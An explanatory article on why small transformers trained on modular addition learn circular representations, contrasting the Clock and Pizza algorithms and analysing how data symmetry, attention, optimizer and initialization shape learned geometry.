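# Why Networks Trained on the Same Symmetric Task Learn Different Internal Geometry

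## Modular addition, learned circles and inductive bias

A neural network represents its inputs as vectors (lists of numbers), and after training these vectors often form a recognisable shape. In many language models, for example, the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, want to know where these shapes come from. They depend partly on the data and partly on how the network is built and trained.

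Much of the careful work concerns modular addition, a task small enough for researchers to check every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to compute a + b mod 59. Both learned from the same addition table and got every sum right. They differed only in the attention layer, which training could adjust in one network but not in the other. Zhong and colleagues found two different algorithms, the Clock in the network with adjustable attention and the Pizza in the other.

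Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that both networks run the same algorithm on equivalent shapes. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. The disagreement is large for a one-layer network and a table of 3,481 sums, and some of it probably comes from people wanting different things from an explanation.

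### The task

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, written p. On a twelve-hour clock, p is 12, and three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). When p is 59, the numbers run from 0 to 58, and 40 + 30 = 11 (mod 59), because 70 − 59 = 11.

For p = 59, the whole task is a table of 59 rows and 59 columns. Zhong and colleagues trained each network on a random 80 per cent of the cells and held out the rest for testing. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied a range of such tables and compared the task to a Sudoku, in which some cells have entries and the network has to fill in the blanks.

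The network receives each number as a symbol, without its decimal digits, so nothing in the input places 3 nearer to 4 than to 50. Any order among the 59 symbols has to come from the table. Power and colleagues point out that, as a result, addition mod 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers mod 97 are the same task for a network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

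*The Discrete-Log Clock* applies that fact to a transformer that multiplies mod 113. The network's internals look disorderly when the numbers are listed in their usual order, but orderly when the numbers are sorted by discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to give each number mod 113. Researchers can therefore miss a learned shape if they list the symbols in the wrong order.

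### Inside a one-layer transformer

The two networks of Zhong and colleagues share the following parts.

An embedding is a table of trainable vectors, one for each symbol. Each of the 59 numbers has a vector with 128 entries, so the input "a, b" becomes two vectors, E_a and E_b, each plus a small trainable vector that marks first or second position.

Each position in the input has its own residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

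Each network has four attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each position, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the position where the answer will appear. These weights ordinarily depend on the inputs, but in constant attention the experimenter fixes them all to be equal, so the layer can only add the two embeddings and apply a linear map to the sum.

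The next layer has 512 ReLU neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream and replaces any negative result with zero. With constant attention, this replacement is the only nonlinear step in the network.

Finally an output matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into 59 logits, one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit wins. Leaving out the position vectors and constant offsets, the whole computation is short:

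- after attention: x = E_b + Σ over heads of M_h (w_a E_a + w_b E_b)
- after the ReLU layer: y = x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x)
- logits: W_U · y

M_h is the linear map of head h, w_a and w_b are that head's attention weights, and the W's are trainable matrices. The two networks differ only in whether w_a and w_b can vary with a and b.

### How the numbers come to lie on a circle

After training, the embedding table holds 59 points in a space of 128 dimensions, which nobody can look at directly. Principal components make it visible. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Zhong and colleagues plotted the points on the first two components and usually found a circle, for both kinds of network. Up to rotation and scale, the position of the number a on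 it is

E_a = (cos 2πka/p, sin 2πka/p).

The integer k is the frequency. It says how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. With k = 1 they go round once in their ordinary order, like the hours on a clock face, 6.1 degrees apart. With k = 17, one of the frequencies that Zhong and colleagues found in the constant-attention network, each number sits 17 places on from the one before it:

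| Number a | Angle for k = 1 | Angle for k = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 6.1° | 103.7° |
| 2 | 12.2° | 207.5° |
| 3 | 18.3° | 311.2° |
| 4 | 24.4° | 54.9° |
| 7 | 42.7° | 6.1° |

Both columns use the same 59 positions on the circle and differ only in which number goes at each position. At k = 17, the neighbour of 0 is 7, followed by 14, 21, and so on.

Suppose each number n sits on a circle at the angle 360°·kn/59. Addition modulo 59 works with either k = 1 or k = 17, because adding a fixed number always turns the circle by a fixed angle. For 3 + 4 at k = 1, the angles are 18.3° and 24.4°, which add to 42.7°, the position of 7. At k = 17 they are 311.2° and 54.9°, which add to 366.1°, or 6.1° after a full turn, again the position of 7. Any k from 1 to 58 gives the 59 numbers separate positions because 59 is prime. Modulo 12, by contrast, k = 2 would put 0 and 6 in the same position.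 The frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so for p = 59 there are 29 different arrangements.

One circle is enough in principle but leaves little room for error, because the nearest wrong answer is only 6.1 degrees from the right one. Networks therefore learn several circles, in different directions of the 128-dimensional space. Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 in their constant-attention network. The numbers 0 and 7 are neighbours on the first of these circles but 128 degrees apart on the second, so the second circle helps distinguish numbers that are easily confused on the first. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same arrangement in an earlier transformer with p = 113, whose later layers relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

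Nothing obvious in the addition table favors those five over the others. Some networks that get every sum right arrange the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions instead of a circle.

### Training, and what grokking has to do with it

Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the right answers. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the weights. Gradient descent moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Adam rescales that step separately for each weight, using running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. This separate scaling may make Adam favour the coordinate axes over other directions.

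Weight decay steadily shrinks weights towards zero. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate operation, with settings that shrink every weight by 0.2 per cent at each step. This decay is strong: a weight halves about every 350 steps if the loss gradient does not counteract it, and the run lasts 20,000 steps.

Its effect shows up most clearly in grokking, Power and colleagues' name for a delay they noticed in small networks. The network fits its training examples almost at once, but does badly on the test examples for a long time before it begins to get those right too. In their best-known example, division mod 97, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while test accuracy took close to a million. Nanda and colleagues saw a shorter delay with addition mod 113. Their transformer quickly fitted the 30 per cent of the addition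 table it was trained on, and generalized to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the data.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorizes the training cells. Then, while training and test accuracy stay flat, it gradually builds the circles and the mechanism that adds on them. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when weight decay removes the memorized answers. Weight decay favours the circular solution because it solves the task with smaller weights.

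The long middle stretch of training is the useful part for explaining a learned shape. A memorized table and a working method of addition fit the training cells equally well, so something other than the training data must determine which one the network learns.

It is unclear how much weight decay contributes to grokking. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data in complicated ways. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. One possible explanation is that they trained on small random batches, which add noise, while Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step. Power and colleagues found that noise also helps generalization. We can't tell from these two experiments, though, because they also differ in the task,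 the number of layers and the length of training.

### The question

Three terms keep the causes and the effects apart.

A data symmetry is a transformation of inputs and answers that leaves the task unchanged. For example, the addition table stays correct if we shift both a and the sum by 5, or if we swap a and b.

A learned geometry is the shape that a network's internal vectors for different inputs form, together with how that shape lies relative to the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the network's behaviour. Two networks can therefore contain the same circle and give the same answers, but differ in whether the circle lines up with particular coordinates.

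An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes training favour one solution over others that fit equally well. It can come from the architecture, the optimizer, the regularization or the initialization.

There is a serious case that learned geometry comes mainly from symmetry in the data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied how language models arrange the months in a circle. They found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this regularity produces the circle in simple models that learn word vectors from such counts. They conclude that these shapes "originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from shifts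 to much more general families of transformations, with the milder conclusion that geometry is "often" a consequence of symmetry in the data.

Still, the proof by Karkada and colleagues depends on the model as well as the data. It covers models that learn only from how often pairs of words occur together and have enough dimensions to store the result. Symmetry in the data also cannot by itself explain why two networks trained on the same data differ. If the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms, some inductive bias must have caused the difference. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the two networks do the same thing, there is no difference to explain, and that part of the explanation no longer needs the attention layer.

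Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat modular addition as a test of universality, the hypothesis that similar networks form similar internal mechanisms when they learn from similar data. Anyone who hopes to apply findings from one network to another relies on some version of this hypothesis.

The task is to determine which features of a learned geometry the data explain, and which need the architecture, the optimizer, the weight decay or the initialization. The answer may differ for the circular arrangement of the numbers, the frequencies the network uses, the way it combines the circle for a with the circle for b, and the orientation of the result relative to the axes. The test is to keep the addition table fixed, change one of the other factors, train again from several random starts, and measure whether the geometry changed.

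## Work out what the symmetry of the data fixes

The addition table alone determines some features of a learned geometry, and the rest depend on an inductive bias or on chance.

### The symmetries of the table

Three kinds of relabelling keep every sum correct:

- Shifts. Add s to a, t to b and s + t to the answer. With s = 5 and t = 7, the sum 10 + 20 = 30 becomes 15 + 27 = 42. For p = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 shifts.
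- The swap. Exchange a and b and keep the answer.
- Multiplication. Multiply a, b and the answer by the same number m, from 1 to 58. With m = 3, the sum 10 + 20 = 30 becomes 30 + 1 = 31 (mod 59).

Together they make 3,481 × 2 × 58 = 403,796 transformations, but only some are also symmetries of Zhong and colleagues' transformers. Both inputs use the same embedding table, so relabelling a relabels b in the same way, and a shift is a symmetry of the architecture only if s = t. Swapping a and b is not an exact symmetry either, because the residual stream at the answer position starts as E_b and receives E_a only through attention.

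### From shifts to circles

Suppose a linear map L turns one list of 59 values into another, and suppose it respects shifts: moving every value s places along and then applying L gives the same result as applying L and then moving. The entry of L in row a and column b can then depend only on a − b, so write it as ℓ(a − b). Now apply L to a wave of frequency k, the list whose b-th value is cos(2πkb/p). The a-th value of the result is

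Σ_d ℓ(d) · cos(2πk(a − d)/p) = A_k cos(2πka/p) + B_k sin(2πka/p),

where A_k = Σ_d ℓ(d) cos(2πkd/p) and B_k = Σ_d ℓ(d) sin(2πkd/p).

L turns a cosine of frequency k into another wave of frequency k, with a new amplitude and phase, and does the same to the sine. It therefore maps the plane spanned by the two into itself. The 59-dimensional space of lists splits into one constant direction and 29 such planes, one for each nonzero frequency.

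For the embedding, the map to look at is the table of inner products E_a · E_b, which measure how similar two number vectors are. If the similarity of two numbers depends only on a − b, this table is a linear map that respects shifts. It is also symmetric, since E_a · E_b = E_b · E_a, and that makes every B_k zero. What remains is

E_a · E_b = A_0/p + (2/p) Σ_k A_k cos(2πk(a − b)/p).

Points on circles have exactly these inner products if there is one circle per frequency, with radius √(2A_k/p), and the circles lie in perpendicular planes. Any other set of vectors with the same inner products is a rotation or reflection of this one, so a shift-respecting embedding must consist of circles, though some radii may be zero.

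A network that puts the numbers on a line, at cos(2πka/p), lacks the shift symmetry, because the product of two positions depends on a + b as well as on a − b. Networks that learn such lines still get every sum right, so the symmetry of the table does not force the embedding to be symmetric.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan and colleagues apply the same algebra to the months. Their map is a table of how much more often than chance each pair of months occurs together in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Averages of the entries for months the same distance apart account for 87 per cent of its variation. The two strongest planes in the learned vectors have frequencies 1 and 2. The median step from one month to the next is 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with 30 and 60 in theory.

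In that case the data also rank the frequencies. The text determines ℓ, which determines the A_k, and the largest A_k give the largest circles. Text can rank the frequencies because the calendar lacks the multiplication symmetry. For example, if the month numbers are multiplied by 5, January and February are no longer neighbours. The addition table has that symmetry, so it cannot rank the frequencies in the same way.

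### What stays open

There are 29 frequencies for p = 59, so a network that uses three of them can have any of 29 × 28 × 27 / 6 = 3,654 sets. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues ended up with 17, 3 and 44. The complete table cannot make that set better than all the others, because any trained network can be turned into a second one with the same loss. The second network gives each number a the vector that the first gave to 3a, and scores each answer c with the logit that the first gave to 3c. It gets a + b right whenever the first gets 3a + 3b right, because 3a + 3b = 3c exactly when a + b = c. Its weights are the old ones with the rows in a different order, so they have the same size, and its loss over the complete table is the same.

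Its circles have changed frequency from k to 3k. A network with frequencies 1, 5 and 14 becomes one with 3, 15 and 42, which are equivalent to 3, 44 and 17 because k and 59 − k are mirror images. The sums and the size of the weights give no reason to prefer either network.

Running m from 1 to 58 turns any set of three frequencies into 29 different sets, because m and −m give mirror images. The 3,654 sets therefore fall into 126 families of 29. Symmetry makes the members of a family equally likely, but some families can still be more likely than others. Training may well favor sets whose frequencies work well together, for example by keeping wrong answers far from the right one. But no single frequency, such as 17, is more likely to appear than any other.

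The symmetry doesn't fix the number of frequencies either. One frequency solves the task in principle, all 29 would also work, and every relabelling turns a network with three circles into another network with three circles. Something else has to favour a few large circles over many small ones. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) take this to be the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. They prove for stylized networks that maximizing the margin is enough to specify the learned features, and that for modular addition these are waves of the kind above. Their result concerns what training favours, so it relies on an inductive bias that the table does not contain.

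How the network combines a and b depends on how much of the shift symmetry it keeps. Write f(a, b, c) for the logit of answer c. If the logits respect every shift, we can choose s = −a and t = −b, which gives

f(a, b, c) = f(0, 0, c − a − b).

The score then depends only on how far c is from the right answer. If the logits respect only equal shifts, the most we can do is choose s = t = −a, which gives

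f(a, b, c) = f(0, b − a, c − 2a),

and the score may also vary with the difference between a and b. The Clock has logits of the first form and the Pizza has logits of the second. Both algorithms solve the table, and the shared embedding guarantees at most the weaker symmetry, so the data cannot decide between them.

The phases behave similarly. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ). Shifting a and b by the same amount moves φ and ψ by the same angle, so their difference doesn't change. The architecture and the training therefore determine whether the two phases agree, which decides whether a group of such neurons forms a disc or a torus.

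Finally, the symmetries of the table do not fix the orientation of the circles' planes relative to the axes of the embedding space, because they reorder the 59 symbols and do not act on the space's 128 coordinates.

### From a symmetric table to a symmetric distribution of networks

The comparison so far covers only finished networks, and training could still introduce a preference among them. Ruling that out requires considering the whole procedure. If a transformation leaves the data, architecture, initialization and update rule unchanged, then a training run and its transformed copy are equally likely, and so are the networks they produce.

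Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give this an exact form. Training draws starting weights W₀ at random, applies an update rule F a fixed number of times to a training set of inputs x_i with labels y_i, and returns the function f_W given by the final weights. Let G be a group of transformations of the inputs. Their theorem assumes three things for every g in G:

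1. The architecture can absorb g. There is a matching transformation τ(g) of the weights such that f_{τ(g)W}(g·x) = f_W(x) for all weights and inputs, and the τ(g) combine in the same way as the g do.
2. The update rule respects the pair. Updating on the original data and then applying τ(g) gives the same weights as applying τ(g) first and then updating on the transformed data (g·x_i, y_i).
3. The starting weights τ(g)W₀ have the same distribution as W₀.

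Under these assumptions, training on the transformed data and evaluating at g·x gives the same distribution of outputs as training on the original data and evaluating at x. Researchers call such a training procedure equivariant under G.

The proof is by induction on training steps. One run starts at W₀, and a second, trained on the transformed data, starts at τ(g)W₀. By assumption 3, the two starting points are equally likely. By assumption 2, the second run's weights equal τ(g) times the first run's after every step. By assumption 1, the second run's predictions at g·x then equal the first run's at x.

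Here the training set is itself symmetric, so transforming it only reorders the examples. Both runs then have the same training data, so the final weights W and τ(g)W must have the same distribution.

The theorem moves the inputs and keeps the labels fixed, but shifting the addition table also moves the answer. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in one version of the task by training the network to tell whether a + b = c, given a, b and a candidate c. The label is then the same after every relabelling. For a network with 59 logits, it is enough for τ(g) to reorder the rows of both the embedding and the unembedding. The second assumption holds because the optimizer applies the same rule to every row, and the third holds if the rows of both matrices start as independent draws from one distribution.

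The theorem constrains the distribution over runs, not any single run, just as a fair die still lands on one face. For the complete table, the relabellings that send a to ma + s can carry any two different numbers to any other two, so every pair is equally similar when averaged over many runs. For example, 0 and 1 are as similar as 0 and 7. The average has 29 circles of equal size, which amounts to 59 points all at the same distance from each other. A circle is visible only because each run settles on a few frequencies of its own.

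### Where the argument fails

The training split is the most common way the symmetry breaks. Shifting the table moves some training cells onto held-out ones, so the training set isn't symmetric, and a particular split may well favour a particular frequency. If each run draws a new split, the symmetry holds across the collection of runs, because every split is as likely as its shifted copy. If a researcher trains a hundred networks on one fixed split and finds frequency 17 too often, the excess may come from the split.

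The encoding of the inputs can also break the symmetry. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a two-layer network receives a and b as shifted copies of a fixed list of numbers x, and must return x shifted by a + b. The network learns the frequencies in x one after another, strongest first. A list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere contains all frequencies at equal strength, which amounts to giving the network bare symbols. In any other list, some frequencies may be stronger than others, and the choice of list then determines the choice of frequencies.

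The optimizer and the initialization matter in a more selective way. Li and colleagues worked out which training procedures respect which transformations of the inputs, for networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron:

| Transformation of the inputs | First layer starts as | Optimizers that respect it | Penalties on the weights that respect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the coordinates | Independent draws from one distribution | Gradient descent, AdaGrad, Adam | L1, L2 and similar |
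| Flipping signs | Draws symmetric about zero | Gradient descent, AdaGrad, Adam | L1, L2 and similar |
| Rotations and reflections | Independent Gaussian draws | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | L2 |
| Any invertible linear map | All zeros | Newton's method | None |

Adam, like the older AdaGrad, rescales each weight's step separately. Relabelling the 59 numbers only reorders coordinates, so Adam preserves that symmetry and the argument about frequencies still holds. Adam does not preserve rotational symmetry, so the circles may have a preferred orientation under Adam, whereas they have none under gradient descent from Gaussian weights.

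The last column of the table goes back to *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004), which compares two penalties in logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. This is the squared length of the weight vector, so rotating the vector does not change it. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values, which rotation can change. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41. L1 therefore favours solutions that line up with an axis. In Ng's experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, raising the number of inputs to 1,000 barely affected the classifier with L1, while the error with L2 approached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

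The symmetry here is a property of the training procedure, and the trained network need not share it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, illustrate the distinction with a fully connected network. With fixed weights, its output generally changes when the input is rotated, but training it from Gaussian weights with gradient descent is rotation-equivariant. The symmetry of the procedure depends largely on the initialization. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, training is equivariant to reorderings of the input coordinates. If that distribution is also symmetric about zero, training is equivariant to sign flips as well, and only a Gaussian gives equivariance to all rotations.

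### What an equivariant procedure pays

A procedure that treats all rotated versions of a task alike needs enough data to distinguish them. Ng proved that for every rotation-invariant algorithm there is a task in which the label depends on whether a single input passes a threshold, yet the algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε, where n is the number of inputs and ε is the tolerated error. With the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

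Li and colleagues drew the same comparison between architectures. Their inputs are 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is whether the sum of squares in the first half exceeds that in the second. Any rotation-equivariant procedure needs on the order of d² examples, while a small convolutional network, which shares weights across positions, needs a number that does not grow with d. This bound does not apply to Adam, but a weaker one covers every procedure that is equivariant to reordering the inputs, including Adam. When the task is to tell two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them, such procedures need at least d/10 examples for d pixels, and the convolutional network again needs a fixed number. A fully connected network can represent everything the convolutional one can, so the gap comes from the architecture and the training procedure together.

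Abbe and Boix-Adserà study computing time rather than the number of examples. One of their hard tasks, related to modular addition, is to compute the sum mod 8 of d inputs, each +1 or −1. To learn it, a fully connected network with a symmetric initialization must learn equally well every version of the task in which some unknown inputs have their signs flipped. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random examples, cannot do that in a reasonable time if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. These results require an exactly symmetric training procedure, and some also require exactly symmetric data. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that real data are rarely symmetric under a group of transformations, and they leave the approximate case open. The addition table is one of the few tasks with exactly symmetric data.

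For two-number addition, symmetry limits what a network can learn early in training. At first the network behaves approximately like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. If that measure respects every reordering of the symbols, it depends only on which numbers two examples share, so it cannot reflect the fact that 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 have the same answer. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such methods generalize only if they see at least a constant fraction of the possible examples, however large p is. Two-layer networks that leave this phase and keep their largest weight small can generalize from a fraction that shrinks as p grows. In their experiments, two-layer networks and simple transformers left this phase only after fitting the training data, which is consistent with the long delay in grokking.

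So the procedure works the same way for all 59! orderings of the numbers, but only 59 × 58 = 3,422 relabellings of a shared embedding keep the table correct. Any order in a trained network therefore comes from the table.

### A symmetry that the usual order hides

Multiplication mod 113 also has a shift symmetry, but we see it only when we sort the numbers 1 to 112 by discrete logarithm, as Nguyen did for the one-layer transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock*. In base 3, the logarithms of 9, 27 and 17 are 2, 3 and 5, since 3⁵ = 243 = 17 (mod 113). To multiply 9 by 27, we can add 2 and 3 and look up the number with logarithm 5, which is 17. In this order, the multiplication table is the addition table mod 112.

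Nguyen measured how strongly each frequency occurs in the embedding and summarized the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. With the numbers in their usual order, the coefficient was 0.07 and no frequency stood out. When the numbers were sorted by logarithm, the same weights gave 0.58, with strong frequencies at 2, 8, 47 and 56. After sorting, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, whereas none did before. Earlier researchers had looked at the usual order and concluded that multiplication needs all frequencies. Anyone who compared an addition network with a multiplication network in the usual order would report two different geometries and look for an inductive bias to explain a difference that comes from the ordering.

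When Nguyen repeated the training from other random starts, about 80 per cent of the runs showed the same mechanism, but the frequencies differed each time. Across ten primes from 59 to 113, the networks used between four and seven frequencies.

The argument about frequencies changes, however, because the modulus is now 112 = 16 × 7, which is not prime. Only multiplication by numbers that share no factor with 112 keeps the reordered table correct, and such a multiplication never turns frequency 56 into 47. Frequency 56 does not even give a circle, since it puts the even logarithms at one point and the odd ones at another. The 56 frequencies fall into nine classes, according to the largest factor they share with 112, and the symmetry makes frequencies equally likely only within a class. The structure of the table could therefore make some classes more likely than others. The four frequencies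 that Nguyen found in his main network come from four different classes, but one network is too few to tell whether this is due to chance.

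## Change the attention: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

The addition table leaves open how a network combines the circle for a with the circle for b, and Zhong and colleagues trace the choice to the attention. They call their constant-attention transformer, which runs the Pizza, Model A, and the ordinary one, which runs the Clock, Model B. (One sentence in their paper has the two names the wrong way round.)

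Both algorithms start with the same circles. For a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, so the number n sits at the angle wn. The algorithms differ in how they get from the angles wa and wb to the angle w(a + b).

### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues discovered the Clock in their transformer for addition mod 113 and called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues gave it the shorter name. It has three steps:

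1. Place the inputs on the circle, at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply the components and combine the products:
   - cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos(w(a + b))
   - sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = sin(w(a + b))
3. Score each candidate answer c:
   - cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. It does not depend on a − b.

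The network adds the scores from its circles. An answer that is 8 too high mod 113 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is well below the correct answer's.

Step 2 needs multiplication, and most of a transformer can only add and apply the ReLU. Attention can multiply, because a head multiplies weights that depend on the inputs by vectors that also depend on the inputs. Let A be the head's weight on a, let 1 − A be its weight on b, and let V_a and V_b be the vectors it carries over from the two positions. Its output is

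A·V_a + (1 − A)·V_b = ½(V_a + V_b) + (A − ½)(V_a − V_b).

The second term is a product. Nanda and colleagues found that A is very nearly ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, which explains 98 to 99 per cent of its variance in each head. Take the simplest such wave, so that A − ½ = g(cos wa − cos wb) for some constant g, and look at the part of V that carries the sine. The product is

g(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = g[½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin(w(a + b))].

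Its last term is the sine of the sum, which step 2 requires. Each of the other two terms depends on only one input. The cosine part instead gives a mix of cos(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a − b)), which the ReLU layer has to separate.

The evidence for the algorithm as a whole is strong. Nanda and colleagues approximated all 1.4 million of the network's logits, one for each a, b and c, by a sum of five waves cos(w(a + b − c)), which explained 95 per cent of the variance. Replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the formula leaves out was slightly worsening the network's predictions. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, gave the same result with three or four frequencies each.

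The evidence about where the multiplication happens is weaker. In the network analyzed, only two of the four heads multiply, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads carry almost identical vectors and have opposite attention patterns, so their product terms cancel and their combined output is V_a + V_b. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the ReLU layer therefore receives a plain sum, the same input constant attention would give it, and has to do the multiplying itself.

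### The Pizza

Constant attention removes the product term and leaves the ReLU layer only the sum of the two embeddings. Half of that sum is the midpoint between the two points on the circle. By the usual rules for adding cosines and sines,

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, in the direction w(a + b)/2, or in the opposite direction if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. The angle w(a + b)/2 is half the angle that the network needs.

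A clock face shows how the midpoint gives the sum. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies towards half past twelve, or 0.5, and doubling 0.5 gives 1, which is 10 + 3 (mod 12). The midpoint between 4 and 9 lies towards half past six, and doubling 6.5 gives 13, which is also 1 (mod 12). All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices like those of a pizza. The two ends of a line are 180 degrees apart, and doubling the angle makes that a full circle, so both ends give the same answer.

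The network therefore has to double an angle without multiplying. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which is exact at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and never off by more than 0.17. Write the midpoint as (m₁, m₂) and let t = w(a + b)/2. The rest of the algorithm takes three lines:

- u = |m₁| − |m₂| = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))
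- v = |m₁ + m₂|/√2 − |m₁ − m₂|/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b))
- logit of c = u cos wc + v sin wc ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The line for v is the line for u with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons are enough for one circle.

The final formula is the Clock's, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b and comes from the sum. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of the waves in a and b that treats the two inputs alike has the form cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b, so no choice of input weights for the ReLU layer can remove this factor.

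The factor matters most when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Take 30 + 1 = 31 (mod 59), where a − b = 29, on the three circles of Model A:

| Frequency | Angle between 30 and 1 | Factor \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 128° | 0.44 |
| 3 | 171° | 0.08 |
| 44 | 134° | 0.39 |

The circle with frequency 3 contributes almost nothing to this sum, so the answer has to come from the other two. For 15 + 15, all three factors would be 1.

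Model A also contains a partial remedy. For each of the three circles, Zhong and colleagues found another with twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. On a circle of frequency 2k the midpoint already points in the direction w(a + b), at a signed distance cos(w(a − b)), so nothing needs doubling. The network uses this midpoint with a minus sign, which gives the score

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

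If a and b are nearly opposite each other on the original circle, w(a − b) is close to 180 degrees and the factor in front is close to +1. For 30 + 1, the factor is 0.99 on the circle of frequency 6, which makes up for the 0.08 at frequency 3. If a = b, however, the factor is −1 and lowers the score of the right answer, so the accompanying circle is useful only as a correction.

By the end of training, Model A barely needs its accompanying circles. It still gets 99.7 per cent of sums right without them, and they reach only 16.7 per cent on their own. They seem to help more early in training. After 600 epochs (passes through the training data), removing such a circle from a constant-attention network lowered its accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. The conjecture is that weight decay prunes these circles once the main ones work well.

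### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Trained networks use many more than eight neurons per circle. Zhong and colleagues analyzed a related network without attention and found 44 neurons for its main circle. The neurons' combined output closely matched a wave in the doubled angle, but the individual weights looked irregular.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the rule behind such weights in transformers with constant attention. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, each neuron receives cos(t + φ), where t = w(a + b)/2 as before and φ is a phase of its own. Its output raises or lowers the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is therefore twice the input phase, and in the network that they studied most closely a straight line fits this relation with an R² above 0.99. (R² is the share of the variance that a fit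 explains.)

The phases of the neurons spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

To see why, let θ = φ + t. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which we can split into

cos 2θ · cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a + b − c)).

The sine part cancels because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. The ReLU is zero outside −90 to 90 degrees, and the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range is ⅔.

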